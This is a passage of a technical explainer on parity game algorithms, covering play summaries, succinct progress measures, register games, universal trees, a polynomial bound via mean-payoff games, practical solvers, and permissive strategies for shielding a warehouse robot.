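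Odd played badly here, since Odd can win from vertex 2 by always moving to 5. On the play 2, 5, 2, 5, ..., slot 0 alternates between 2 and 5 forever and no other slot fills. If the play starts at 3 and Even always moves to 4, the eighth visit to 4 fills slot 3.

To solve the game, the algorithm builds a larger game whose positions each pair a vertex with a summary. Even wins the larger game by reaching a position where the top slot is filled, so one attractor computation finds the winner. The numbers in filled slots never decrease from lower slots to higher ones, which limits the example to at most 96 unfinished summaries. With five vertices, the larger game has at most 480 positions plus the target.

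### Why the summary identifies the right winner

*A short proof of correctness of the quasi-polynomial time algorithm* (Gimbert and Ibsen-Jensen, 2017) proves that Even wins the parity game exactly when Even can force the top slot to fill.

Suppose first that Odd can prevent the top slot from filling, and consider any infinite play in which it never fills. An even priority always changes the summary, so if the summary eventually stops changing, only odd priorities occur from then on and Odd wins the play.

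If the summary keeps changing, let slot ℓ be the highest slot that changes infinitely often, and let c be the highest priority that occurs infinitely often. From some point on, slot ℓ is always filled, because only a change in a higher slot could empty it. Whenever c occurs, slot ℓ either contains c already or receives it through the overwrite rule. Since the slot keeps changing, a smaller number must repeatedly replace c. The overwrite rule can only increase a number, so these replacements must come from the carry rule, which replaces only odd numbers. Therefore c is odd, and Odd wins the play.

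For the converse, Gimbert and Ibsen-Jensen read the summary as a binary number in which a slot with an even number counts as 1 and any other slot as 0. After the tenth vertex in the table, this number is 0101, or 5. They prove that if the number is x, some final part of the play divides into at least x consecutive pieces, each with an even highest priority. In the example, the five pieces are

2 | 6, 3 | 4, 3 | 6, 5, 2, 5 | 2

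The j-th piece begins the last time a carry brings the number to j. Suppose the highest priority in this piece were odd. Its first occurrence would overwrite a slot at least as high as any that had changed since the piece began. This would reduce the number below j, and the number would later have to rise past j again. Gimbert and Ibsen-Jensen show that an overwrite cannot raise it from below j to above j, so another carry would have to bring it to j. This contradicts the piece beginning at the last such carry, so the highest priority must be even.

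Filling the top slot k makes the number at least 2^k, which is greater than n. Two of the pieces must then start at the same vertex, and the part of the play between these two starts is a loop with an even highest priority. No such loop can occur when Odd follows a positional winning strategy. So if Even can force the top slot to fill, Odd has no positional winning strategy, and hence no winning strategy at all.

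### From d to log d in the exponent

The summary has about log n slots with d + 1 possible contents each, so there are about d^(log n) possible summaries. This equals n^(log d), since both are 2^(log n · log d). After accounting for the vertices, edges and rounding, Calude and colleagues obtain a running time of O(n^(log d + 6)) for finding the winner.

The algorithms find a positional winning strategy by repeatedly removing half of the winner's edges at some vertex and solving the game again. If the winner still wins, they keep the remaining half. Otherwise, they keep the removed half. Repeating this until each of the winner's vertices has one edge left takes time O(n^(log d + 7) · log n).

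If d is at most log n, the running time is O(n^5), which is polynomial. The numbers in the filled slots never decrease, so adding its slot number to each entry makes them strictly increasing. The entries then correspond to a subset of a set of about 2 · log n numbers, and there are on the order of n² such subsets. Recording which slots are empty multiplies the count by about n, and choosing the current vertex multiplies it by n again. This makes about n^4 positions with at most n edges each.

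Calude and colleagues mention reactive synthesis as an application in which d is much smaller than n. Piterman's determinization turns a Büchi automaton with ten states into a parity automaton with at most 7 × 10^16 states and 20 priorities. If the automaton comes close to this size, the base-2 logarithm of its number of states is about 56, which exceeds the number of priorities, so the polynomial bound applies. But n is then at least 10^16, so solving the game is still infeasible.

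The table below shows how many priorities a game with a million vertices must have before the new bounds fall below the older ones. It includes a second bound for the same method, O(2^d · n^4), which Calude and colleagues credit to Chatterjee. The comparison sets constant factors to 1 and ignores the unspecified constants in the older exponents, which favours the older algorithms.

| Older bound | n^(log d + 6) is smaller from | 2^d · n^4 is smaller from |
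|---|---|---|
| n^d (Zielonka) | 10 priorities | 5 priorities |
| n^(d/2) (small progress measures) | 21 priorities | 9 priorities |
| n^(d/3) (Schewe) | 34 priorities | 15 priorities |

Chatterjee's bound is the smaller of the two new ones up to 190 priorities. Beyond that, the other is smaller because its exponent grows only with log d. For a game with a million different priorities, it is about 10^156, while Schewe's bound has two million digits.

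These crossing points compare guarantees, not running times. At 34 priorities, n^(log d + 6) is about 3 × 10^66 steps, and at 15 priorities Chatterjee's bound is about 3 × 10^28. Sharper analyses give lower figures, but they are still impractical. For games with at most log n priorities, Gimbert and Ibsen-Jensen reduce the bound to about m · n^2.55, and Jurdziński and Lazić's algorithm takes time O(m · n^2.38). With a million vertices and five million edges, Jurdziński and Lazić's bound is still about 10^21 steps.

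### Shorter labels for progress measures

The 2017 algorithm builds its entire reachability game before solving it, so it needs quasi-polynomial memory on every input, even easy ones. The algorithm in *An Ordered Approach to Solving Parity Games in Quasi Polynomial Time* (Fearnley, Jain and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by using the summaries as labels in a progress measure. It stores one summary for each vertex and raises it when necessary. The paper also presents the first implementation of a quasi-polynomial algorithm, tested on small examples.

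Jurdziński and Lazić keep the original progress measures but write their labels more compactly. The labels in a small progress measure form a tree in which the first counter selects a branch at the root, the second selects a branch at the next level, and so on. This tree has height d/2 and at most n leaves, because there are only n vertices. The edge condition only compares labels, so the branches can have any names that preserve their order.

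Jurdziński and Lazić name the branches at each node with bit strings, including the empty string. Strings that begin with 0 come before the empty string, and strings that begin with 1 come after it. At each node, they choose a branch with at most half of the leaves on either side and name it with the empty string. They then repeat the procedure on each side, adding 0 to the front of names on the left and 1 to the front of names on the right.

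For example, suppose the root has three branches that lead to one, six and one leaves. Numbering the branches in binary takes two bits at the root and three at the next level, or up to five bits per leaf. In the new scheme, the branches at the root are named 0, the empty string and 1. The six leaves below the middle branch can be named 00, 0, 01, the empty string, 10 and 1, so no path uses more than two bits.

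Each bit at least halves the number of remaining leaves, so a path needs at most about log n bits in total, however many levels the tree has. A label records these bits and the level each belongs to, which takes about log n · log d bits. There are therefore roughly n^(log d) possible labels instead of n^(d/2).

The algorithm then raises labels as before, storing only one per vertex. It uses O(n · log n · log d) bits of memory, which is about 12 megabytes for a million vertices and 20 priorities with constants set to 1. The final labels also directly give Even a positional winning strategy, which is to follow any edge that satisfies the condition.

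### Register games

Lehtinen's method replaces a parity game with many priorities with a larger one that has few. The player Even has k registers, ranked from 1 to k, each of which stores the highest priority seen since its last reset. At each move, Even may reset one register. Resetting the register of rank i produces the new priority 2i if the stored priority is even and 2i + 1 if it is odd. The register then moves to rank 1, and those that were below it move up one rank. If Even resets nothing, the new priority is 1. Even wins if the highest new priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

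In the five-vertex game, one register is enough for Even to win from vertex 3. Even moves to 4 each time and resets the register after each visit. The register contains 4 at each reset, so the new priority 2 recurs and 3 never occurs.

In other games, Even may need more registers to isolate the even priorities that matter from lower odd ones. No number of registers helps Even if Odd wins the original game, but log n + 1 are always enough if Even wins it. A game with a million vertices therefore needs at most 20 registers, and the new game has at most 41 priorities even if the original has thousands.

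Positions in the new game also record the register contents, so there are about d^k · n of them. The logarithm of this number is on the order of (log n)². The number of priorities in the new game is only logarithmic in n, so even an older algorithm with that number in the exponent takes quasi-polynomial time. *Register Games* (2019) gives the bound as 2^(O((log n)³)). If a class of games needs only a fixed number of registers, the method solves it in polynomial time.

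### Looking for small winning regions first

Parys modified Zielonka's recursion to limit the size of the dominions that some recursive calls search for. A dominion is a set of vertices where a player can win without the play ever leaving the set. At most one of several disjoint dominions can contain more than half of all vertices, so searching for dominions of any size in every call of Zielonka's loop is wasteful.

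In the modified algorithm, each call receives a size limit for each player and has to find only the dominions within these limits. Lehtinen and colleagues present a version that replaces the loop with three recursive calls. If the highest priority is even, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Call the algorithm on the same game with half the limit for Odd, and remove the vertices it assigns to Odd.
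2. Set aside Even's attractor to the highest priority, and solve the rest with one priority fewer and both limits unchanged. Remove Odd's attractor to the vertices where this call finds a win for Odd.
3. Repeat the first step on the remaining vertices.

When Odd has a dominion with at most p vertices, where p is the limit, the first call removes every dominion inside it that has at most p/2 vertices. Lehtinen and colleagues prove that if any of the original dominion is left, the first two calls together remove more than p/2 of its vertices. Fewer than p/2 remain, so the third call can find them with the halved limit.

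Each limit starts at n, so the algorithm can halve it only about log n times before it reaches 1. For a million vertices and 20 priorities, the formula for the number of calls gives about 10^27, while the bound n^d is 10^120. The running time is O(m · n^(4.9 + 2 · log(1 + d/(2 · log n)))), which is polynomial if d is at most a constant multiple of log n.

Parys's first version kept Zielonka's loop but used the full limit for Odd in only one call per loop. It runs in n^(O(log n)) time, and this bound does not improve when there are few priorities.

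### Universal trees

Czerwiński, Daviaud and colleagues (2018), in *Universal trees grow inside separating automata*, found that the methods of 2017 and 2018 share a structure, the universal tree, although they look different. An ordered tree is universal for n leaves and height h if every ordered tree with at most n leaves and height at most h fits into it without changing the order of the branches.

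For three leaves and height 2, the branches at the root can divide the leaves in four ways: 3, 2 + 1, 1 + 2 or 1 + 1 + 1. A nine-leaf tree, with three branches and three leaves on each, has room for all four. So does a five-leaf tree whose three branches have one, three and one leaves, in that order. No universal tree can be smaller, because it needs a branch with three leaves for the first division and two other branches for the last.

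A progress measure assigns each vertex of the game to a leaf of a tree with at most n leaves and height d/2. Since this tree is not known in advance, an algorithm can use the leaves of a universal tree as labels. Small progress measures use the full tree with n branches at every node, which has n^(d/2) leaves. The bit strings of Jurdziński and Lazić define a much smaller universal tree. For a million vertices and 20 priorities, the full tree has 10^60 leaves, while the smaller one has at most 9 × 10^13, by the formula of Czerwiński and colleagues. The size of the tree determines the running time up to a small polynomial factor.

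Separating automata, an idea from Bojańczyk and Czerwiński, give a common description of the play summaries and register games. A separating automaton reads a play and must accept it if every loop has an even highest priority. It must reject every play that Odd wins, and it may accept or reject any other play. This is easier than recognising exactly the plays that Even wins, but it suffices because the winner can play positionally. Combining the automaton with the parity game produces a safety game.

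Czerwiński and colleagues show that play summaries, succinct progress measures and register games all yield separating automata. They prove that the states of every such automaton contain a universal tree. Conversely, they construct a separating automaton of the same size from any universal tree.

Parys's recursion does not use a separating automaton, but Lehtinen and colleagues point out that the recursive calls in its two versions follow the shapes of two universal trees. Jurdziński and Morvan generalised the recursion to work with any universal tree. Czerwiński and colleagues prove that every universal tree has at least quasi-polynomial size, so a polynomial-time algorithm has to avoid searching through such a tree.

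## Can parity games be solved in polynomial time, and which solvers are fast in practice?

Parity games can be solved in polynomial time. This follows from a theorem about games with numerical rewards that Lu, Xiao and Fang proved in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (2026). The degree of the polynomial is so high that the resulting algorithm has no practical use. The fastest solvers in practice mostly use older methods that take exponential time in the worst case.

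### The status before November 2026

Deciding the winner of a parity game is in both NP and co-NP, because the winner's positional strategy is a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. In 1998 Jurdziński showed that the problem is also in the subclasses UP and co-UP. UP contains the NP problems in which every positive answer has exactly one certificate, and co-UP is its counterpart for negative answers. Because a player may have several winning strategies, Jurdziński converted the parity game into a game with numerical payoffs and used its values, which are unique, as the certificate.

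Nobody has proved that a polynomial-time algorithm is impossible, and van Dijk (2024) points out that such a proof would imply P ≠ NP. But the quasi-polynomial algorithms published since 2017 cannot be improved to run in polynomial time. *Priority Promotion with Parysian flair* (Benerecetti, Dell'Erba and colleagues, 2025) notes that all of them can be derived from separating automata, so they are subject to the quasi-polynomial lower bound that Czerwiński and colleagues proved on the size of universal trees. For a game with a million vertices, the bound requires a tree with at least about 7 million leaves if there are 20 priorities, and about 4 × 10^21 if there are 200. *Beyond Value Iteration for Parity Games* (Koh and Loho, 2025) states that the algorithms must explore a large part of the tree on worst-case inputs.

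*Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, 2025) claims a polynomial-time algorithm that avoids universal trees. The algorithm uses a new type of attractor to find a smallest dominion, removes it, and repeats until no vertices are left. Its stated running time is O(n² · (n + m)), or about 3.6 × 10^14 steps for the warehouse product. A year later the paper was still in its first version, and no one seems to have published a confirmation or refutation. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) still mentions only quasi-polynomial algorithms for parity games. Lu and colleagues' theorem shows that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, but it is not evidence that van der Heijden's is correct.

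### Turning priorities into rewards

In a mean-payoff game, two players move along a graph, and each move earns a reward. One player, Max, tries to maximize the long-run average reward, and the other, Min, tries to minimize it. Both players have optimal positional strategies.

A parity game with n vertices can be converted to a mean-payoff game in which Even plays as Max, Odd plays as Min, and every move from a vertex of priority p has the reward (−n)^p. Rewards are positive for even priorities and negative for odd ones, and a single visit to a high priority on a loop outweighs the visits to all lower ones.

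When both players use positional strategies, the play eventually repeats a loop of at most n vertices. If the highest priority p on this loop is even, the vertices with priority p contribute at least n^p, and each of the at most n − 1 other vertices subtracts at most n^(p−1). The total is therefore at least n^p − (n − 1) · n^(p−1) = n^(p−1), which is positive. If p is odd, the same calculation with the signs reversed gives a negative total. Player Even therefore wins the parity game from exactly those vertices where Max can guarantee a positive average.

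The five-vertex game that illustrated Zielonka's recursion shows the effect. Its vertices are named after their priorities, so the rewards for leaving vertices 2 to 6 are 25, −125, 625, −3,125 and 15,625. The average reward is 250 in the loop between 3 and 4, and −1,550 in the loop between 2 and 5. With optimal play, a game that starts at 3 or 4 ends in the first loop, and a game that starts at 2, 5 or 6 ends in the second. The signs of these averages agree with the winners that Zielonka's algorithm finds.

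The rewards are huge, but they take few bits to write down. With a million vertices and 20 priorities, the largest is 10^120, which takes 399 bits. In general, a reward needs about d · log n bits, which is polynomial in the size of the game. Older algorithms for mean-payoff games did not benefit from this short encoding. For example, the time bound of Zwick and Paterson's algorithm grows in proportion to the rewards, so the conversion makes it exponential.

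The algorithm of Lu and colleagues is strongly polynomial for games without random moves. The number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the number of vertices and edges, whatever the rewards are, and the numbers in the computation keep a polynomial length. Lu and colleagues do not mention parity games, but their theorem applies to parity games through the conversion. The lower bound on universal trees does not apply, because the algorithm compares the payoffs of strategies rather than searching for a labelling of the vertices by leaves of a tree.

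### Halving the gap between two guarantees

The algorithm first replaces the long-run average with a discounted sum, which multiplies a reward earned h moves from now by β^h for some discount factor β below 1. This factor has to be close enough to 1. In the five-vertex game, Even could move from 3 to 6 and earn 15,625 once, after which Odd would lead the play into the loop with the negative average. If β is below about 0.889, this reward outweighs everything that follows, and Even's best strategy for the discounted game loses the parity game.

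Lu and colleagues use the rewards to compute a β that is always close enough to 1. The required β can be so close to 1 that earlier time bounds, which grow with 1/(1 − β), are no longer polynomial. So they needed a method for discounted games whose number of operations does not depend on β.

Their method keeps one strategy for each player. Max's strategy guarantees a certain payoff L at each vertex, which is what Max receives if Min responds as well as possible. Min's strategy similarly limits Max to a payoff U. The true value lies between L and U, and if the two are equal everywhere, both strategies are optimal. Both are easy to compute because only one player still has choices. If W is the largest gap between U and L at any vertex, a round proceeds as follows:

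1. Take the midpoint between L and U at each vertex as an estimate of its value.
2. Compute a surplus for each edge: its reward, plus β times the estimate at its end, minus the estimate at its start.
3. Find a correction for each vertex between −W/4 and W/4. At Max's vertices, it must equal the largest sum of an edge's surplus and the correction at that edge's end. At Min's vertices, it must equal the smallest such sum. Sums outside the permitted range count as its nearest limit.
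4. Switch a player's move to the edge that determined the correction wherever the corrected estimate promises that player a better guarantee.

Lu and colleagues prove that the new L is at least the midpoint plus the correction minus W/4, and that the new U is at most the midpoint plus the correction plus W/4. The new gap is therefore at most W/2.

Suppose Even starts the five-vertex game with the bad move from 3 to 6, and Odd with the bad moves from 2 to 6 and from 6 to 3. With β = 0.9, the largest gap is 88,176, at vertex 2. In the first round, all five corrections are at the lower limit, Odd switches both of its moves to vertex 5, and the gap shrinks to 1,592. In the second round, Even switches its move at vertex 3 from 6 to 4, and the gap closes.

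Repeated halving eventually brings the gap to 0 only because the gap can't take arbitrary values. Every possible gap is a combination of the same m · n · (n + 1) numbers with small whole-number coefficients. Lu and colleagues show that all positive combinations lie in at most m · n · (n + 1) ranges. The ratio between the ends of each range may be enormous, but it has only polynomially many digits, so repeated halving crosses the range in polynomially many rounds. A gap below the lowest range must be 0.

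Step 3 makes the algorithm impractical. Its corrections depend on each other in loops. Lu and colleagues find them with a search procedure adapted from an OpenAI paper on linear programming. The number of probes grows with the 60th power of the number of vertices. With the constants in the proof, one call to the search for the five-vertex game would make more than 10^62 probes, although the corrections are easy to find by hand.

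Even ignoring constants, n^60 is smaller than the 2017 bound of n^(log d + 6) only for games with more than 2^54 (about 1.8 × 10^16) priorities. Lu and colleagues report no experiments, and a direct implementation could not finish even this example. Synthesis from LTL would remain doubly exponential even with a practical polynomial-time algorithm for parity games.

### Other game algorithms of October and November 2026

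On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which solve 372 major open problems according to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026). The index *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a group of them on quasi-polynomial algorithms for parity games, mean-payoff games and stochastic games, in which chance chooses the move at some vertices. A quasi-polynomial bound had been known for ordinary parity games since 2017, but earlier deterministic algorithms for mean-payoff games took exponential time in the worst case.

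Soleymani and Farina independently reached a similar bound in the same month. They treat the values of a discounted game as the fixed point of a function that takes a list of estimated values, one for each vertex, and updates each estimate from those of its successors. Applying the function to two different lists brings them closer together, so only one list stays unchanged. The algorithm keeps a cube that contains this list and shortens the cube's sides by one eighth in each round. It works for any function that brings points closer in this way, even one that does not come from a game. Known reductions extend the result to stochastic parity games, such as the warehouse with a hostile person and randomly slipping wheels.

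On 24 November OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of optimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the ellipsoid method already solved this problem in polynomial time, but its number of operations may grow with the number of digits in the input. A linear program can compute optimal values when only one player has choices, but it does not directly solve a game in which both players do, because the equations then contain both maxima and minima.

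*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also reports a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games with perfect information, in which the players always know the current position. With the reductions that Soleymani and Farina list, this algorithm would solve both ordinary and stochastic parity games. Lu and colleagues' theorem is less useful for games with random moves. Each additional random vertex roughly squares their time bound, and a model of a warehouse robot that can slip at any position has thousands of such vertices.

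| Result | Problem | Time bound |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 5 October | Stochastic mean-payoff games: which vertices have a value of at least 0? | 2^O((log L)²) for an input of L bits |
| Soleymani and Farina, October | Simple stochastic games and, by reduction, stochastic parity games | Quasi-polynomial |
| OpenAI, 24 November | Linear programs | Strongly polynomial |
| Algorithm reported by Kalai, November | Stochastic games with perfect information | Polynomial |
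| Lu and colleagues, November | Mean-payoff games with k random vertices | N^O(2^k), where N is the number of vertices and edges plus 2 |

OpenAI's October manuscripts are at different stages of verification, and only some have been formalized in the proof checker Lean, according to *OpenAI Math Collection*. Huiberts mentions a Lean certificate for another result of 24 November, the refutation of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the number of steps between corners of a polyhedron. The polynomial bound for parity games rests on a conventional written proof. Lu and colleagues fully prove the search procedure they adapted, so their theorem does not depend on OpenAI's paper being correct.

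### Which solvers are fast?

In *Oink*, van Dijk implemented many parity game algorithms in one tool and compared them on random games and games from real applications. The ranking was almost the reverse of the theoretical one, with Zielonka's algorithm among the fastest despite its exponential worst case and the quasi-polynomial algorithms the slowest. *A technique to speed up symmetric attractor based algorithms for parity games* (Thejaswini, 2022) likewise reports that many descendants of Zielonka's algorithm significantly beat other kinds of solvers on standard benchmarks.

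One reason is that progress-measure algorithms search only for a proof that Even wins. They identify a vertex as won by Odd only when its label has risen past the last leaf of the tree. Jurdziński, Morvan and colleagues (2020), in *A symmetric attractor-decomposition lifting algorithm for parity games*, describe these algorithms as having the best worst-case bounds but being limited by this asymmetry. Zielonka's algorithm looks for wins by both players, and a single attractor computation can determine the winner from thousands of vertices.

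*Priority promotion* speeds up Zielonka's recursion by combining partial results from different levels. Benerecetti and colleagues call it one of the most efficient current approaches. It works with quasi-dominions, sets where a player has a strategy that wins every play that stays inside forever, although the opponent may be able to leave. The algorithm labels each quasi-dominion with a priority. If the opponent can escape only into sets that the player holds at higher priorities, the algorithm promotes the quasi-dominion to the lowest of those priorities and merges it with the set there. Once the opponent cannot escape, the quasi-dominion is a dominion, and the algorithm can remove it from the game.

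For example, suppose Odd must move from vertex 6 to vertex 2, and can stay at 2 or return to 6. Neither vertex alone is a dominion for Even, because Odd can leave it. But Odd's only way out of 2 leads to 6, so the algorithm promotes 2 to priority 6. Odd cannot leave the combined set {2, 6}, and Even wins from both vertices. In a larger game, the promotion may skip dozens of levels of recursion between the two priorities.

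Van Dijk also developed *tangle learning*. A tangle is a strongly connected part of the graph (every vertex in it can reach every other) where one player has a strategy that wins every loop. The opponent must leave the tangle or lose, so the solver can store the tangle and treat it as a single step in later attractor computations. In van Dijk's experiments, the method was competitive overall and the fastest on large random games.

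*Strategy iteration* starts with any strategy for one player. In each round, it computes the opponent's best response and switches to moves that improve the result, stopping when no switch helps. It usually needs few rounds, but Friedmann constructed games on which it needs exponentially many. *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (2026) gives a further negative result for a version that changes one move at a time.

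*Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) partly explains why strategy iteration does so well on mean-payoff games. It proves that variants of strategy iteration take polynomial time on average when small random noise is added to the rewards. This explanation does not extend to parity games by converting priorities to rewards. The paper's model scales all rewards to between −1 and 1, which shrinks the reward for priority 1 to about 10^−114 in a game with a million vertices and 20 priorities. Noise of any ordinary size would be far larger than that reward and could change the winner. With noise small enough to preserve the winner, the time bound would no longer be polynomial.

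A solver can also combine good practical performance with a quasi-polynomial guarantee. Parys's recursion is relatively fast for a quasi-polynomial algorithm, and Benerecetti and colleagues built it into priority promotion. Priority promotion merges sets across levels of the recursion, but Parys's size limits change from level to level. A set found under one limit may not meet the stricter requirements of another level, so promoting it would be unsound. The hybrid therefore promotes only dominions that it found without relying on a size limit. It keeps the other sets at their level, where they can absorb promoted vertices. The hybrid usually relies mostly on priority promotion, and it performed very well on the benchmarks Benerecetti and colleagues tried.

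### Why do the worst cases rarely come from specifications?

The bad inputs for these solvers were deliberately designed. *A Parity Game Tale of Two Counters* (van Dijk, 2018) describes a family of games that takes exponential time for a wide range of algorithms, including tangle learning and a version of priority promotion for which no such family was previously known. Van Dijk later found that these games are hard for most of the solvers in Oink and also slow down the quasi-polynomial ones.

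Van Dijk traces the difficulty to *distractions*, vertices whose priority looks good for a player who should avoid them. Vertex 6 in the five-vertex game is a distraction for Even. A solver that starts with high priorities must first determine that Odd wins from there. One distraction adds little time, but a game can contain many, arranged so that resolving each one makes the solver re-evaluate the earlier ones. The solver then steps through their combinations much like a binary counter, so every extra bit doubles the work.

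Such a construction must use more and more priorities as the games grow, because Zielonka's algorithm takes polynomial time when the number of priorities is fixed. Typical requirements need only a few priorities. "Visit A infinitely often" and "answer every request" each need two, however large the warehouse is.

The environment can also keep the number of passes small. With an unrestricted person, the warehouse game has priorities 1 and 2, and the classical Büchi algorithm has a bound of 40,000 passes. Each pass removes the positions from which the person can stop the robot from completing another round of the stations, so the number of passes depends on how many rounds the robot can complete before the person blocks it permanently. On a floor of 10 by 10 cells, the person can reach any station within 18 moves and stay there. Even if stations A and B are adjacent, the robot needs two moves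 per round and can complete only about ten rounds. About a dozen passes are therefore enough, and they take a few million steps, compared with 7.36 billion in the worst-case bound.

Solving time is harder to predict for specifications with many interacting liveness requirements. Determinization can add priorities as the automaton grows, so a long formula can produce a game with enough priorities for a solver to take exponential time. But Benerecetti and colleagues observe that the families of games known to be hard for Zielonka's algorithm and priority promotion are still not relevant in practice.

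## What must a shield compute beyond the winner of the game?

A parity game solver returns the two winning regions and one positional winning strategy for each player. Used as a shield, Even's strategy would leave the agent a single move at every position. The warehouse robot has 9,900 turns at which it can still avoid a collision, with 45,540 possible moves in total. The solver's strategy would allow 9,900 of these moves. The safety shield allows every move that stays in the winning region, so it forbids only 1,688, or less than 4%.

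*Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) proves that no shield for a safety game can allow more plays than the rule of permitting every move that stays in the winning region. A winning strategy can never leave this region, because the opponent could then force a violation. The rule therefore allows every play of every winning strategy, and it needs no memory.

Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, computed such a strategy for a robot and an opponent robot on a 10 by 10 grid. The strategy left 19,440 positions, the same number as in the warehouse. Extracting it took 300 seconds on a laptop, and a learning agent took another 772 seconds to find its best behaviour within the strategy.

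### Why the same rule fails for liveness

Suppose a fence keeps the person off the floor, so the only remaining requirement is to visit A infinitely often. The robot can reach A from each of the 100 cells, so all of them belong to the winning region and the rule "stay in the winning region" forbids nothing. The robot can therefore move back and forth between two other cells forever without visiting A.

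Permanently forbidding a few moves does not produce a most permissive shield either. Let A be a corner cell with neighbours C and E, and let D be the cell diagonal to A, next to both C and E. One winning strategy allows the step from C to D but makes the robot continue from D through E to A. Another allows the step from D to C but not the step from C to D. A most permissive memoryless strategy would have to include both, but then the robot could alternate between C and D forever without reaching A, so the strategy would not be winning.

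Memory does not help, because the strategy "wait up to k moves, then go to A" wins for every number k, and a strategy that allowed all of these would also allow waiting forever, which loses. Bernet and colleagues prove more generally that a game has no most permissive winning strategy if some losing play stays inside the winning region forever, so only games that amount to safety games have one.

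An agent that maximizes reward can run into the same problem. In an example by Wen and colleagues, the agent receives a reward of 10 for every move it makes from one state, but must eventually leave for a state that gives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving on the first move earns 10, leaving on the tenth earns 65, and leaving on the fiftieth earns 99.5. Staying forever would earn 100 but violates the specification. Every winning strategy can be improved by waiting one more move. A liveness shield therefore has to exclude some winning behaviour, and the designer has to decide which.

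### From parity to safety by counting

Bernet and colleagues settle for a smaller target. They call a winning strategy permissive if it allows every play of every memoryless winning strategy. To compute one, they add a counter for each odd priority. Its limit is the number of vertices with that priority. In their games the lowest recurring priority decides the winner. If the highest one decides instead, the rules are:

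- At a vertex with odd priority p, add 1 to the counter for p and reset the counters for lower priorities.
- At a vertex with an even priority, reset the counters for all lower priorities.
- If a counter is already at its limit, carry the 1 to the counter for the next higher odd priority, as in ordinary addition. If there is no higher counter, Even loses.

The result is a safety game in which Even only has to avoid an overflow. If the highest recurring priority in a play is odd, higher priorities eventually stop resetting its counter, which then grows until it overflows. Even therefore wins every play without an overflow. Conversely, a memoryless winning strategy for Even never causes an overflow, because a play that follows it can return to a vertex with odd priority p only after passing a higher even priority, which resets p's counter.

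On the fenced floor, A has priority 2 and the other 99 cells have priority 1. The counter runs from 0 to 99, so the 100 cells become 10,000 positions. In a cell that is k moves from A, the robot is safe as long as the counter is at most 99 − k. It can move freely until it has just enough moves left to return to A.

The enlargement is worse in bigger games. The warehouse product has 40,000 positions, nearly all with priority 1, so the safety game has about 1.6 billion. Each additional odd priority multiplies the size again. In a game with a million vertices spread evenly over 20 priorities, the ten counters have about 10^47 possible combinations of values.

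A tool does not have to build this game. If Even can win from a vertex with one counter setting, Even can also win with any lower setting. A single number per vertex, the highest setting from which Even still wins, therefore describes the whole strategy. Bernet and colleagues compute these numbers in time O(n^(d/2+1)). Their algorithm is Jurdziński's small progress measures, so a solver that uses it also produces a permissive shield. In the example with a million vertices, the numbers take 20 bytes each, or 20 megabytes in total. At run time, the shield updates its counters and allows a move if the new setting does not exceed the number stored for the next vertex.

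Bernet and colleagues left open whether less memory would be enough. It is, because the separating automata of Czerwiński and colleagues also accept every play of a memoryless winning strategy and can therefore replace the counters. In the same example, such an automaton has about 10^14 states, compared with 10^47 settings for the counters, but the lower bound on universal trees still applies.

### Deadlines chosen by the designer

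The limit of 99 moves on the fenced floor comes from the number of cells, not from the task. A designer can instead choose a deadline, such as "visit A at least once in every 40 moves". This requirement is a safety property, so it has a most permissive strategy.

Wen and colleagues measured how a longer deadline affects the reward. On a grid of 3 by 3 cells, a robot had to avoid another robot and visit at least one of two corner cells infinitely often. It earned a reward of 1 whenever the two robots were diagonal to each other, which limits the discounted reward to 10. For comparison, they used a tool for GR(1) specifications to compute a memoryless permissive strategy without a deadline.

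| Counter limit | Highest discounted reward | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| No counter, memoryless strategy | 5.74 | 9.9 s |
| 4 | 8.09 | 9.7 s |
| 8 | 9.24 | 27.3 s |
| 10 | 9.46 | 41.5 s |
| 14 | 9.70 | 83.9 s |
| 20 | 9.86 | 275.9 s |

The shortest deadline increased the reward by 41% over the memoryless strategy without lengthening the training. Doubling the limit from 10 to 20 added only 4% more reward and took 6.6 times as long.

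Each additional goal with a deadline multiplies the number of combinations of counter values. If stations A and B each have a deadline of 40 moves, there are 1,600 pairs of counter values, and the 20,000 warehouse positions become 32 million. Ten such goals have about 10^16 combinations. A shield can guarantee a deadline only if there is a limit on how long the environment can delay the robot. Even a person who moves at random may stand on A for longer than any deadline.

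### Strategy templates

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, avoid counters in the game by attaching conditions to Even's edges. A strategy template combines three kinds of condition:

- *Unsafe edges*: Even never takes them.
- *Co-live edges*: Even takes each of them only finitely often.
- *Live groups*: if the play visits the starting vertices of a group infinitely often, Even takes some edge of the group infinitely often.

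Every strategy that meets the conditions wins from the whole winning region. To visit A on the fenced floor, the algorithm works outwards from A. The moves from A's neighbours into A form one live group, the moves from cells at distance 2 to cells at distance 1 form the next, and so on. If A is a corner cell, there are 18 groups. A robot that wanders forever must visit the cells at some distance infinitely often. The live group for that distance requires it to move one step closer infinitely often, and the same holds at each smaller distance, so the robot visits A infinitely often. The conditions don't forbid any single move or limit how long the robot may wait.

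Co-live edges are necessary for objectives such as F G a, which requires the robot to eventually stay at A forever. A robot could satisfy a live group containing the move "stay at A" by staying on every second visit and leaving on the others. Marking the moves away from A as co-live lets the robot leave any finite number of times, but not infinitely often.

For a general parity game, the algorithm follows Zielonka's recursion and records conditions as it finds winning regions. In the five-vertex game that illustrated this recursion, the template consists of one unsafe edge, from 3 to 6. If Even avoids this edge, the play can only alternate between 3 and 4.

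Anand and colleagues show that computing a template has the same worst-case bound as solving the game with the corresponding standard algorithm.

| Objective | Time to compute a template |
|---|---|
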